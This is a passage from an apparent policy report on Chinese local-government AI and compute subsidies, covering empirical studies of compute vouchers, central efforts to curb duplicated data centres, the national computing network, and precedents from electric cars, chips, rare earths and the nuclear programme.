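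Dong and colleagues found stronger effects in the eastern hubs than in the western ones, and in large firms than in small ones. They want cities to direct more compute vouchers to small firms. They also report that the programme reduced regional inequality, but they measured the gap between districts of the same city, not the gap between east and west that the programme was meant to narrow.

In *Easing "Involutionary" Price-Cutting Competition*, Yin Qi, Fan Libo and Niu Biao (2026) examine whether compute helps firms escape price wars, using mark-ups, or a firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. In 29,757 yearly observations of listed firms from 2013 to 2023, having compute was associated with a mark-up 0.0349 higher, against an average of 1.225. At that difference, a product that costs 100 yuan to make would sell for about 126 yuan instead of 122.5.

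Yin and colleagues count a firm as having compute if it holds a licence to run an internet data centre, or owns at least 20 per cent of a company that holds one. About 4 per cent of the observations qualify. This measure would exclude a start-up that trained its model on rented chips but include the owner of an old data centre that only hosts company websites.

The estimate also shrinks as the researchers account for more factors. It falls from 0.12 to 0.06 once they control for firms' size, age and other characteristics, and to 0.035 once they also remove trends common to all firms. Differences they could not measure might reduce it further.

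They try to address this with an instrument based on licences at other firms in the same industry. But the instrument is almost perfectly correlated with each firm's own licence, which is odd for an industry average, so it can do little to separate outside influences from the firm's own decisions.

Yin and colleagues argue that the higher mark-ups do not come from monopoly power, since the increase was clearest in small firms and firms with thin margins. The argument is reasonable, but it does not establish whether customers paid more. Compute may have raised mark-ups by making production cheaper, at no expense to customers, or by letting firms charge more, perhaps for a better product.

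### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, use a formal model to study subsidies, and give the schemes in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu as examples. In their model, one company owns a general AI model, and two rival firms pay it to fine-tune that AI model on their own data. The firms then sell the resulting products, such as legal assistants, to consumers.

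A firm that supplies *V* units of data gets a product of quality *a* + *V*, where *a* is the quality of the original model. Fine-tuning costs the model's owner *cV*² in compute, and preparing the data costs the firm *kV*². Both costs rise with the square of *V*, so each extra unit of data costs more than the one before. The government pays a share *x* of the compute bill, so the owner pays (1 − *x*)*cV*².

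Because the owner's costs fall, it charges less for fine-tuning. The two firms respond by using more data, and their products improve. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, therefore always rises.

Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective if consumer surplus rises by more than the government spends. They prove that this can happen only if *c* + 2*k* is below a threshold, so compute and data preparation both have to be fairly cheap. When compute is expensive, better quality costs a lot, so firms buy little of it. The government also pays towards fine-tuning that firms would have done without help.

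The model is easy to solve if the two firms serve separate customers, and the threshold is then exactly 1. The table shows consumers' gain per yuan of subsidy in this case. The costs are invented, with *k* at 0.3 throughout. The subsidy rates are the maximums in Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai's most generous scheme.

| Share of the compute bill that the government pays | Cheap compute (*c* = 0.2) | Expensive compute (*c* = 0.8) |
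|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.15 yuan | 0.61 yuan |
| 50% | 1.03 yuan | 0.49 yuan |
| 100% | 0.72 yuan | 0.21 yuan |

When compute is cheap, a 30 per cent subsidy is worth its cost and a 50 per cent subsidy is barely worth it. Making compute free is not worth the cost, because firms then do far more fine-tuning than the improvement is worth to buyers. When compute is expensive, no subsidy rate is worth its cost. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the net benefit rises with the subsidy rate, then falls and eventually turns negative.

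They did not estimate these costs for real firms, so the economic model can't show which column China is in. Their test is also strict, because it leaves out the profits of the AI model's owner and the two firms, which can rise too. Chinese vouchers mostly reduce the customer's bill, whereas the subsidy in the economic model reduces the owner's costs. A compute provider with few competitors could respond to a voucher by raising its price.

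As compute gets cheaper, a subsidy that used to waste money can become worthwhile. In China, the scarcity of advanced chips works against this.

### Why a local gain may not be a national gain

The model has only one government, so it cannot show how cities compete for the same firm. Suppose a company with 100 employees moves from one city to another to get a subsidy. The first city loses 100 jobs, the second gains 100, and the country gains none. A difference-in-differences study comparing the two cities would report a gain of 200 jobs, because it would subtract the first city's change of −100 from the second city's change of +100.

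Counts of new firms have a similar flaw. Fang and colleagues used company registrations in each city, so a subsidiary that exists only to collect a subsidy is counted the same way as a new business. Officials described this kind of growth to *Outlook Weekly*, saying that companies were opening branches to get compute subsidies.

Subsidies can also hurt firms outside the comparison. If 30 cities each subsidize a local company to build the same product, each company may grow larger than it would have without its subsidy, yet all 30 may earn less because they compete with one another. Fang and colleagues give this as one explanation for the poor results in late cities.

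Local comparisons can also miss gains. If a subsidised developer in Hangzhou releases a free model that benefits factories in Hubei, the comparison region, the measured effect of Hangzhou's subsidy shrinks even though the country gains more.

To estimate the national effect, researchers would have to add up gains and losses across the country, subtract the cost of the subsidies and consider what else governments could have done with the money. Luo and colleagues come closest to doing this, but their calculation covers industrial policy in general, not AI specifically.

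### Disagreements and old data

The studies reach different conclusions about who benefits. Fang and colleagues found that larger firms received more support. Dong and colleagues found the clearest effects in large firms and market-oriented provinces, while Yin and colleagues found them in small firms and in places where government spending is high relative to the economy.

The contrast over government spending is weaker than it looks, because the gap between the estimated effects on mark-ups (0.045 in high-spending places and 0.024 elsewhere) is well within the margin of error. The studies may really disagree about firm size, but they also measured different things. A large firm may be better placed to use a nearby computing hub, while a small firm that runs its own data centre may be unusual in other ways.

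The studies agree more about productivity. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues found a large and lasting improvement, although local support clearly brought in firms and money.

Hardly any of the data is recent enough to cover compute vouchers, which spread widely only after 2023. Fang and colleagues' tax records end in 2020, and their policy documents end in 2022, as do Zeng and colleagues' data. The two compute studies have data up to 2023, but neither measures vouchers. The best evidence that late copying produces poor results therefore comes mainly from industries other than AI.

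Cities already hold records that would allow a better test. Shenzhen's training vouchers, for example, require a compute bill of at least 500,000 yuan a year. Researchers could compare firms just above that threshold with firms just below it to see which trained more models, hired more people or survived longer. They would need to check whether firms inflated their contracts to qualify, and whether any growth in Shenzhen reduced growth in other cities.

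## The official record of Beijing's attempts to limit duplication

China's leaders have complained publicly about duplicative AI projects since the summer of 2025. The central government also has rules that limit local subsidies, investment funds and data centres. Most of these rules leave room for technology projects, and Beijing keeps asking the same local governments to build and use more AI.

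### Xi's question and the planners' warning

At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that new projects were always "the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles", and asked whether every province should be developing them. Bloomberg's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked the remark to worries about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad. People's Daily put the remark on its front page, so nearly all local officials probably saw it. But in the published remark Xi named no province and set no limit, so officials could easily conclude that he meant other provinces.

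Six weeks later, on 29 August, Zhang Kailin, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI and told regions to build on their own strengths. Fortune noted that the NDRC did not specify which part of the industry needed restraint. Mia Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reported that, at the same briefing, the NDRC said it would keep issuing vouchers for computing power and try out new consumer subsidies for AI products. Local officials could therefore have cited the briefing to defend their own voucher schemes.

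Later statements have been just as open to interpretation, and officials could cite them to support either central planning or leaving decisions to firms. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured computing sites in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for stronger top-level design and efficient use, according to *China Daily* (2026). A month later the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network while the NDRC coordinated, *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reported.

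### The rules on subsidies and funds

The most binding general rules are the State Council's Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since 1 August 2024. Officials must check a draft policy against the regulations before issuing it. Unless a law or the State Council allows it, they may not give chosen firms tax breaks or selective subsidies, shut out goods from other places, or force outside companies to open local branches. More detailed rules from the national market regulator, in effect since April 2025, bar local governments from making a subsidy depend on a company moving its registration or paying its taxes in their area.

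Some AI schemes come close to breaching these limits. Shenzhen redeems compute vouchers only for providers with a legal base or a branch in the city, and Wuhan's East Lake zone supports only companies registered in the zone.

But the regulation has a wide exception. Officials may adopt a policy that restricts competition if it promotes scientific and technological progress, protects national security or serves certain other public interests. They must show that no alternative would harm competition less, and they must set a time limit or a condition for ending the policy. Almost any AI subsidy can be described as promoting technology, and East Lake's officials describe theirs that way. Hangzhou's vouchers and Chongqing's filing reward both expire at the end of 2027, which would help them meet the time-limit requirement, though local subsidies often have end dates anyway.

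Enforcement depends heavily on local officials policing themselves. A department reviews its own draft policies. If a policy will go out in the city government's name, the city's market regulator joins the review, but it works for the same government. Higher-level regulators can make spot checks, summon officials and recommend discipline.

The authorities sometimes expose illegal offers to companies. In June 2024, national auditors reported that localities had improperly refunded about 22.5 billion yuan in taxes, partly through special local policies meant to attract firms. That finding covered all industries and came before the regulation took effect. It is weak evidence about vouchers, which are an open subsidy with published terms. The regulation had been in force for two years when Jiangxi's voucher rules took effect in August 2026, so the provincial government evidently did not think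 the regulation prohibited vouchers.

The rules on investment funds are softer. In January 2025 the State Council's General Office told governments not to set up funds for the purpose of attracting investment, and told counties to keep new funds under strict control. It encouraged governments to lower or drop the requirement that a fund invest a certain amount locally, but a city may keep that requirement. The document is a guiding opinion, so it has no schedule of penalties, and higher-level governments carry it out through their approvals and budgets.

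Dongguan plans to loosen its definition of local reinvestment, in line with part of the opinion, but it still intends to use its funds to attract companies. The prohibition covers only funds set up for that purpose, so Dongguan can say the purpose of its funds is to develop an industry it already has.

Also in January 2025, the NDRC published trial guidelines for a unified national market, the long-standing project to remove trade barriers between provinces. The guidelines forbid localities to exceed national limits on tax, price and land concessions to attract investors. The leadership's annual economic conference that December called for a formal regulation on the unified market, which suggests that the leadership thought trial guidelines were not enough. In the two-city example, a ban worked only when the fine exceeded the gain from cheating, and none of these documents sets such a fine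 for excessive AI subsidies.

### Limits on new data centres

Beijing has more leverage over data centres than over vouchers, because a large data centre needs electricity, land and approvals. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC had tightened its approval conditions. Projects planned after 20 March that year had to provide a power purchase agreement and a utilisation rate, and local governments could no longer take part in small data centres. Reuters also found more than 100 cancelled projects over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

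These cancellations are some of the best evidence that anything changed in practice, but most must have come before the March conditions, and all came before Xi's question could have had an effect. Many local governments probably cancelled simply because they had noticed that the centres earned little.

The limits also seem to lack a firm national threshold, since in September 2026 Sheng Songcheng and colleagues were still proposing that Beijing refuse new centres in places that use less than 40 per cent of their capacity. *Outlook Weekly* reported that state-owned firms had meanwhile found ways around the informal guidance.

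The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) gives these controls a higher status. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without regard to power supply or demand. The plan's instruction to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure" reasserts the central government's authority over where computing capacity is built.

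Schaefer thinks American export controls explain Beijing's new interest in efficiency. The state can do little more to speed up the work of China's chip engineers, but it can make fuller use of the chips the country already has. This is a better explanation than a general dislike of waste, because Beijing tolerated half-used data centres for years while chips were easier to buy.

A five-year plan still doesn't approve or block individual projects. The draft outline of the plan (2026) describes its function as stating national strategy, setting the government's priorities and guiding the behaviour of others. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the same DigiChina forum, thinks the plans long ago became high-level guidance that gives officials flexibility in how they achieve the aims. The word "orderly" has no practical effect until an agency decides which projects are disorderly.

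Other provisions encourage more construction. Triolo notes that the plan supports computing clusters at the national hubs, government purchases of computing services and lower compute costs for small firms. It also refers to exploring "ultra-large" AI clusters and the development of AGI. A province that wants a large cluster can therefore find support for it in the same plan that calls for orderly development.

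### How the national computing network works

Beijing's main answer to scattered data centres is to connect them. In April 2026 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, placed the national computing network among the "six networks", a group of infrastructure programmes that also covers water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. Xinhua justified the network in July by saying that regions had mostly built computing facilities for themselves, leaving many "islands" with scattered resources and different standards.

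The network connects supercomputers, ordinary data centres and AI computing centres with fast optical lines. Its framework is made up of the eight hubs and ten clusters of Eastern Data, Western Compute, plus three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. By mid-2026 China had more than 70 dedicated transmission corridors and had approved 17 regional nodes, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

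The network carries data and computing jobs, as People's Daily (2026) explained in June, and the computation happens wherever the chips are. In this respect it works more like a booking system than like the power grid officials like to compare it with. Under the *Construction Plan for National Computing Interconnection Nodes*, a provider registers its capacity with a node and receives an identifier, roughly an address that other systems can recognise. The provider then connects its equipment through a standard interface. A customer searches the available capacity, and the node's service centre handles the sale and sends the job to the chosen provider.

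MIIT's *Action Plan for Computing Interconnection* (2025) describes a "market-led" system that links the capacity of different organisations. Providers can register capacity in such a system without giving up ownership of their chips to the state. Fang Lei of DataCanvas goes further, arguing that customers should decide how to combine capacity from several suppliers, because they care most about the cost.

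MIIT wants to have standards, identifiers and rules in place by the end of 2026, and to have connected the public capacity of leading computing companies. By 2028 it wants to have "basically" connected public compute across the country. "Public" here appears to mean capacity offered to outside users, which would exclude chips that a company keeps for its own models. If so, the network would miss much of the compute that matters most for frontier AI, even if it is finished on time.

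No single body is yet in charge of dispatching computing jobs. The NDRC and the National Data Administration have a trial platform for monitoring and dispatch. By late August 2026, more than 20 dispatching organisations had joined it and it was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS, Yicai reported, equal to about two-thirds of national AI capacity in June. The China Computing Platform, which MIIT is developing, had also achieved unified national monitoring, according to news at an industry conference two weeks later. *National Compute Monitoring Is in Place* (Guo Qian, Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that the MIIT platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 registered business users and 2,000 products.

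Beijing is trying to reduce the duplication of data centres with several overlapping platforms. Telecom operators and local governments run their own systems, and supercomputers have a separate national network. CAICT's *Research Report on the Architecture of the Computing Internet* (2026) describes the resulting local networks as divided into "strips" by industry and "blocks" by region. This division looks very much like the fragmented authority that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described in the 1980s.

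Monitoring is also much easier than dispatch, which reached only about 7 per cent of AI capacity at the end of 2025. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson said both the technology and the mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch still needed a breakthrough. Real-time information on where the chips are would be valuable to anyone planning a national AGI project, but it would not make a provider accept the project's jobs ahead of its own customers'.

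The network may even weaken the case for restraint. Fang told China Securities Journal that with fast lines, companies can spread their computing investments over several regions and need not judge each site on its own results. This makes sense for a company that is short of chips, but it also gives a county with no local customers an excuse to build a data centre and hope that the network brings some.

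### The Zhengzhou core node

The largest part of the new system is the core node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, which is outside the eight hub regions. The node began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips and reached 60,000 on 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). By September the site had a 100,000-chip system, the Sugon 8000, which People's Daily described as the first of that size built entirely with domestic technology.

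The system does high-precision scientific calculation as well as the low-precision work that AI models need, and it serves 26 fields, including new materials and drug development. It also accepts jobs from elsewhere through the national dispatch system. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of the manufacturer's Henan company, told Xinhua in July that this dispatching had raised utilisation across the network from under 50 per cent to full load. Cao's company sells the equipment, and full load across the network would be easy to show in the official statistics.

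Li Bin, a senior vice-president of the manufacturer, Sugon, made more modest claims in an interview with China Securities Journal (2026). He said that no large model could yet run on 100,000 chips, that engineering problems remained, and that giving a model that many chips would do little to improve its performance. Leading Chinese developers had completed pretraining runs on the system at the scale of 10,000 chips. Li estimated that if the whole machine were used to run finished models instead of training new ones, it could handle 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand for tokens.

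Zhengzhou shows that China can put a large number of domestic chips in one place within months, which a unified AGI effort would require. But the chips serve many users, and even if each one matched an Nvidia H100, which is a generous assumption, the site would have only a twentieth of the capacity that the AI 2027 scenario gives Tianwan in February 2027.

The city presents the national machine as a local achievement. Zhengzhou Daily (2026) wrote in March that the node had made Zhengzhou first in China for both supercomputing and AI computing at a single site, and listed it with the Huawei and Baidu innovation centres the city has attracted. A national project of this kind can replace several smaller local ones, but it also gives cities something new to compete for, because Beijing has to choose a site. Sugon has started work on a second 100,000-chip system with a Beijing research institute.

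### Targets and money that push the other way

The State Council published its AI Plus plan in the last week of August 2025, just before the NDRC's warning. The plan calls for take-up of AI-powered devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A province could meet these targets by renting compute from elsewhere rather than building its own. But local officials compete on such numbers in Zhou's promotion contest, and they have started to set higher targets.

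In June 2026, for example, the Chongqing government's *Implementation Plan for a New Energy and Computing Hub* set these targets, among others.

| Measure | 2025 result | 2026 target | 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable AI compute, in PFLOPS | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Take-up of AI devices and agents | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Companies using compute | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Large models filed | 7 | 10 | 13 |

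Chongqing expects to reach 70 per cent one year before the national deadline and 80 per cent by the deadline. Provinces did the same with growth targets in the 2000s. The city also encourages its districts to issue their own compute vouchers and wants to combine vouchers with loans. In other parts of the plan, it follows Beijing's requests and will connect its dispatch platform to the national one, renovate "old, small and scattered" data centres and use capacity in Xinjiang, in the far west, where power is cheap.

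The central government was already setting targets for compute before the present boom. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* included numerical goals for each year from 2023 to 2025, so a local government that built a data centre in those years was helping to meet a national target even if the data centre was underused.

Beijing also pays for growth through special bonds and a national AI fund whose contributions provinces usually have to match. A province that heeded the warnings and stayed out of AI would lose access to the fund.

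In July 2026 the State Council reviewed progress on the six networks, called them important for stabilising investment, and told officials to speed up work and secure the funds, according to People's Daily (2026). It also asked them to balance construction with use and to pay more attention to management. At another meeting on 11 September it called for a "rational layout", orderly building and better use of market mechanisms, Xinhua reported. In October the party's cyberspace commission again told officials to speed up the network. Local planners facing a slowing economy probably find the call to stabilise investment the clearest of these instructions.

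Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, at least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese, and most of the money would come from ultra-long-term government bonds and state investment funds. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already mentioned 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, as a forecast of total investment in data infrastructure. In September 2026 Guo Mingjun, of a research centre under the NDRC, expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network by 2030. These figures may cover different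 things, and none of them is a budget.

The reported plan could still do more against duplication than the warnings have, because it would change who builds. According to Bloomberg's sources, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. If central bonds also paid for them, a county would have less reason to borrow to build its own and more reason to lobby for one of the state firms' centres. Wasteful spending might then fall even if local governments kept competing.

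### Local plans before and after July 2025

If the warnings worked, plans that local governments wrote afterwards should be smaller, more specialised or less generous than earlier ones. This comparison is possible in only a few places, and the results are mixed.

Before the warnings, Chongqing aimed to have 35 EFLOPS of compute by 2026. Its June 2026 plan raised that target to 50 EFLOPS and added a target of 100 for 2027. The two 2026 targets may count different things, since the new one covers "dispatchable" capacity and may include chips in Xinjiang. Chongqing's planned growth of about 80 per cent a year is also slower than the recent growth in national AI capacity, which rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026.

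In Foshan, by contrast, planned computing capacity shrank. Guicheng subdistrict alone had planned 1,000 PFLOPS in early 2025, but by August 2026 that was the 2028 goal for the whole surrounding district. Officials may have heeded the warnings, or they may have found the original plan unrealistic or chips hard to get.

Local governments show little sign of cutting subsidies, though their paperwork has become more careful. Shanghai announced its compute vouchers at the end of July 2025, less than two weeks after People's Daily printed Xi's question. A year later the city was still promoting compute, model and corpus vouchers, though Yicai specified in an August 2026 headline that it would subsidise compute "in accordance with laws and regulations". E-Town added audits without cutting its offer, and Jiangxi's vouchers are new.

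Beijing wants computing capacity to grow in the hubs, so more building does not always mean defiance. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub. Investment in its computing industry reached 6.02 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, and the industry's revenue grew by 21 per cent. An official in Ulanqab could fairly say that this was the "rational layout" the State Council had asked for. Jiujiang has a weaker defence, because it lies outside all eight hubs and its AI plan begins the year after Xi's question.

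Jiujiang has plentiful power and a place in its province's own computing system, so it can describe its plan as specialisation, and even its case is not clear proof that local officials ignored Beijing. MIIT now wants a structure of hubs, regional centres and small "edge" sites near users, and almost any local data centre fits one of those three categories.

The timing makes the warnings' effect even harder to isolate. Demand for compute soared in the year after Xi spoke, so local governments would have planned more computing capacity whatever he said, though the warnings may have limited the increase. The NDRC could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing which projects it has rejected since March 2025, why it rejected them, and what share of them local governments had backed.

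## Earlier industries in which Beijing faced local duplication

In 1996 China had 130 car companies, which together built only 1.48 million vehicles. Beijing had been trying for years to concentrate the industry in a few large state-owned firms. It had already dealt with duplication in nuclear research, and it later faced it in electric cars, solar panels, computer chips and rare earths. These cases give some idea of how long China takes to turn many local projects into a few national ones, and what Beijing has to control to do it.

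### Electric cars

The 1996 figures come from *How Local China Built the EV Boom* (Lu and Ma, 2026), a study of local governments and private carmakers. Under the "three big and three small" policy, Beijing supported six designated makers of passenger cars, and any new carmaker had to invest at least 1.5 billion yuan. The big state firms rarely agreed to build important plants away from home, so many cities backed small local makers or private companies.

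Local governments could even provide funding that central state banks would not. When the private carmaker Geely bought Volvo's car business in 2010, China's main policy banks refused to finance the deal. Chengdu and Zhangjiakou lent Geely 6 billion yuan, while Daqing and a district of Shanghai bought shares for 4 billion. Chengdu, Zhangjiakou and Daqing each got a Volvo car or engine plant in return.

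In June 2015 the NDRC and MIIT made it easier to start an electric car company. Two years later, a national plan set a goal of 35 million vehicles a year by 2025. According to Oman Observer's *China is sending its world-beating auto industry into a tailspin*, local governments that had relied on property income saw cars as an alternative and competed for electric car makers.

The number of electric-car makers depends on the definition. Center for Jobs' *China Has 487 Electric-Car Makers, and Local Governments Are Clamoring for More* takes the figure in its title from an official tally. Lu and Ma count roughly 100 firms trying to develop and make electric cars in 2019, of which only 12 had both the NDRC's approval to build and MIIT's permission to sell. Ling Chen reports that 400 makers have closed since 2018 and about 100 remain. The larger totals probably include many companies that never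 came close to selling a car.

Local governments also found a way around the licences. Companies that already made petrol cars could get an electric car licence through a simpler procedure, so NIO built its first cars under the licence of JAC, a struggling state-owned carmaker in Hefei. MIIT tolerated this after a think tank of former regulators and state-firm executives lobbied for it. State-owned firms now use a similar workaround when they buy AI servers without formally building a computing centre.

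The resulting industry is very strong. In 2023 China overtook Japan as the world's largest exporter of passenger vehicles. Only three of the ten best-selling brands of electric and plug-in hybrid cars in China in 2024 belonged to state firms or their joint ventures, so most of them did not come from the companies Beijing had originally favoured.

It is hard to say how much of this success was due to public money. CKGSB, a Chinese business school, cites ministry figures showing that the central government spent 152.1 billion yuan subsidizing about 3.17 million vehicles between 2010 and 2022, or roughly 48,000 yuan each. The school argues that subsidies cannot explain the boom, because BYD alone spent more than 180 billion yuan on research over 14 years. But the subsidy figure excludes what cities spent on land, loans and shares.

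Some of that local money produced almost nothing. Rugao, a county-level city in Jiangsu, put 6.6 billion yuan into the carmaker Sailin, which made hardly any cars. In Changzhou, the state-owned carmaker BAIC opened a plant that could build 300,000 cars a year and closed it in 2023 because sales were weak. Changzhou did much better with Li Auto, a private start-up that helped attract some of its main suppliers to the city. By the end of 2024, 32 of Li Auto's more than 100 suppliers were based there.

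China's electric car industry is still consolidating eleven years after Beijing opened it. City News Service's *It's survival of the fittest in China's brutal electric car market* reports that 41 of 73 electric car start-ups were selling fewer than 1,000 cars a month. The consultancy AlixPartners expects most of the weaker brands to disappear eventually, according to Caixin's *Eight Out of 10 of China's NEV Brands Will Disappear by 2030* (2024). Even if they are gone by 2030, the shake-out will have taken about 15 years.

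### Why weak carmakers stay open

*China's Subsidies Are Fueling “Involutionary” Competition in the Auto Sector*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, examines how subsidies, such as payments to people who scrap or trade in an old car, keep weak carmakers in business. In August 2024 the central government doubled the scrappage payment to 20,000 yuan for buyers of electric cars, and local governments started their own trade-in schemes. The 20,000-yuan payment takes 20 per cent off a 100,000-yuan car but less than 7 per cent off a 300,000-yuan one, so it favours makers of cheap cars.

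Sales had been concentrating in fewer firms, but that trend reversed in the month the payment doubled. The number of car companies defaulting on their bills, which Rhodium uses as a rough measure of exits, also grew more slowly from mid-2024. The top three battery makers' market share fell from 80 to 73 per cent in the year to May 2025.

The timing fits Rhodium's explanation, though BYD also lost sales to new models released in those months. The study is weaker evidence about local governments than it appears, because the central government pays most of the money. Rhodium estimated central support for car buyers at 342 billion yuan in 2025, including tax exemptions. Provinces did set their own trade-in payments, and in 2025 Beijing capped these at 15,000 yuan for electric cars to stop provinces from outbidding one another. A cap like this can work because the payments are public and easy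 to compare, unlike a private offer of cheap land to one company.

Individual companies provide more direct evidence of local protection. In 2018 a state-owned firm in Changle county, Shandong, lent more than 1 billion yuan to the carmaker Levdeo. The county cut off the money only in 2023, after Beijing issued policies against such support. Chen reports that Levdeo's owner then accused the county's party secretary of making the company report output of 7 billion yuan when the real figure was 2.5 billion. Neta, another carmaker, had local state investors in at least three cities and went bankrupt owing 26 billion yuan.

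Jobs give local officials a reason to delay closures. The Wire China found from company reports that carmakers had created nearly a million jobs since 2020. Subsidies extend far beyond favoured industries. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) cites research showing that more than 98 per cent of companies listed on China's mainland exchanges received them in 2020. It argues that the state uses subsidies to protect employment and social stability as well as to develop technology.

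Duplication in the solar panel industry, as in electric cars, has not yet ended. Chen lists both among the industries with thin profits and too much capacity. Between 2011 and 2016, Beijing dealt with overcapacity in heavy industry largely by telling state-owned firms to merge and cut output. Chen argues that the present mix of private companies, state firms and local backers in solar and electric cars is harder to control.

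### Chips: a failure and a success in Wuhan

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), the best-known failure in Chinese chipmaking, registered in Wuhan's Dongxihu district in November 2017. It planned to invest 128 billion yuan and make some of the most advanced chips in China, and the local authorities expected it to create 50,000 jobs. The two people who ultimately controlled the company were little known in the industry, but HSMC hired a former research director of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, as chief executive, and his reputation helped it recruit engineers.

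The district put in the first 200 million yuan. HSMC's main owner never paid the 1.8 billion it had promised, according to South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* (2021). In 2019 a court froze the land for the project's second phase after a contractor complained about unpaid bills. That December the company held a ceremony for its first advanced chipmaking machine, then used the machine as security for a bank loan of more than 500 million yuan.

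In July 2020 the district government revealed that most of the money was missing. It took over HSMC in November, and early the next year the company asked its staff to resign, having never made a chip. The $18.5 billion often cited as the size of the failure was the planned investment. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reports that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan never arrived, so at most about 16 billion can have gone into the project.

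Beijing's controls limited the damage by keeping HSMC from applying for central funding, because the company had not finished the land and environmental paperwork for its second phase. But Beijing did not stop the district from going ahead. In October 2020, after more than ten government-backed chip projects had failed in two years, the NDRC criticised companies that had "blindly taken on projects" and promised closer supervision.

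Beijing was also funding the chip industry throughout these local projects. In 2014 it had set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 343 billion yuan in its first two rounds. Local governments set up chip funds worth more than 300 billion yuan. By the end of 2019, according to Caixin, about 50 large chip manufacturers had received 1.7 trillion yuan from all sources.

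One of the Big Fund's successes, the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory, is in the same city as HSMC's empty buildings. But central funding did not guarantee good management. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2022 the party's anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments.

Part of HSMC's investment kept its value because most of the engineers had new jobs within weeks. But ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* reports that hundreds of construction workers never received all their pay, so one venture investor's comparison of the company to a dead whale that feeds the rest of the ocean understates the harm.

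### Rare earths: state ownership and two decades of mergers

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as magnets, electric motors and wind turbines. Beijing had far more legal control over them than over cars. In 1991 it placed the valuable southern clay deposits under central management and barred private companies from mining them. But illegal mining continued, often with help from local governments that wanted raw materials for their processing industries. In one county in Jiangxi, about 20 officials were involved in illegal mining and bribery.

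Central ministries proposed merging the rare earth industry into national groups in 2002, but the plan failed. Southern provinces did not want to give an important local industry to a state-owned group based elsewhere. Beijing introduced mining quotas in 2006, and in 2011 the State Council again called for mergers and strict approval of new processing plants (IEA, *Suggestions on promoting the sustainable and healthy development of rare earth industry*, 2022). *Situation and Policies of China's Rare Earth Industry* (2012), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, reported more than 600 cases of illegal exploration and mining. Officials had ordered 13 mines and 76 smelting and separation companies to stop production.

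By 2017 six state-owned groups held nearly all the rare earth quotas, and provincial or city governments still owned three of them. In December 2021 the central agency that supervises state-owned companies approved a merger of three of the six, according to *Of Chinese Behemoths* (Michot Foss and Koelsch, 2022). The merger left four large producers, 19 years after the first proposal. The industry has since come under two conglomerates, one in the north and one in the south, according to *China Is Moving Rapidly Up the Rare Earth Value Chain* (Brink News).

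It is also uncertain whether the mergers stopped illegal mining. By one estimate, illegal production fell below 20 per cent of the total after 2014, but by another it rose above half after 2017.

The rare earth case suggests that provinces may not obey quickly once Beijing calls something strategic. Officials in Beijing had recognised the metals' strategic value by the early 1990s. The comparison with AI is imperfect, however, because those officials never faced a deadline, and an illegal mine in the hills is easier to hide than a data centre with 10,000 chips and its own substation.

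### The nuclear weapons programme

China's leaders decided on 15 January 1955 to develop atomic energy and, secretly, an atomic bomb. In 1958 the Great Leap Forward brought a campaign for everyone to take up atomic research. The historian Chen Yue writes in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (2025) that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened local atomic institutes in places such as Xi'an, Wuhan and Guangzhou. In 1961 and 1962 the state merged these institutes, mostly into a few in Shanghai, Lanzhou, Sichuan and northern China.

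The bomb programme had continued in central institutes throughout. At the end of 1962 the party put it under a special committee of 15: Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. The committee could move people, materials and money between ministries. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970.

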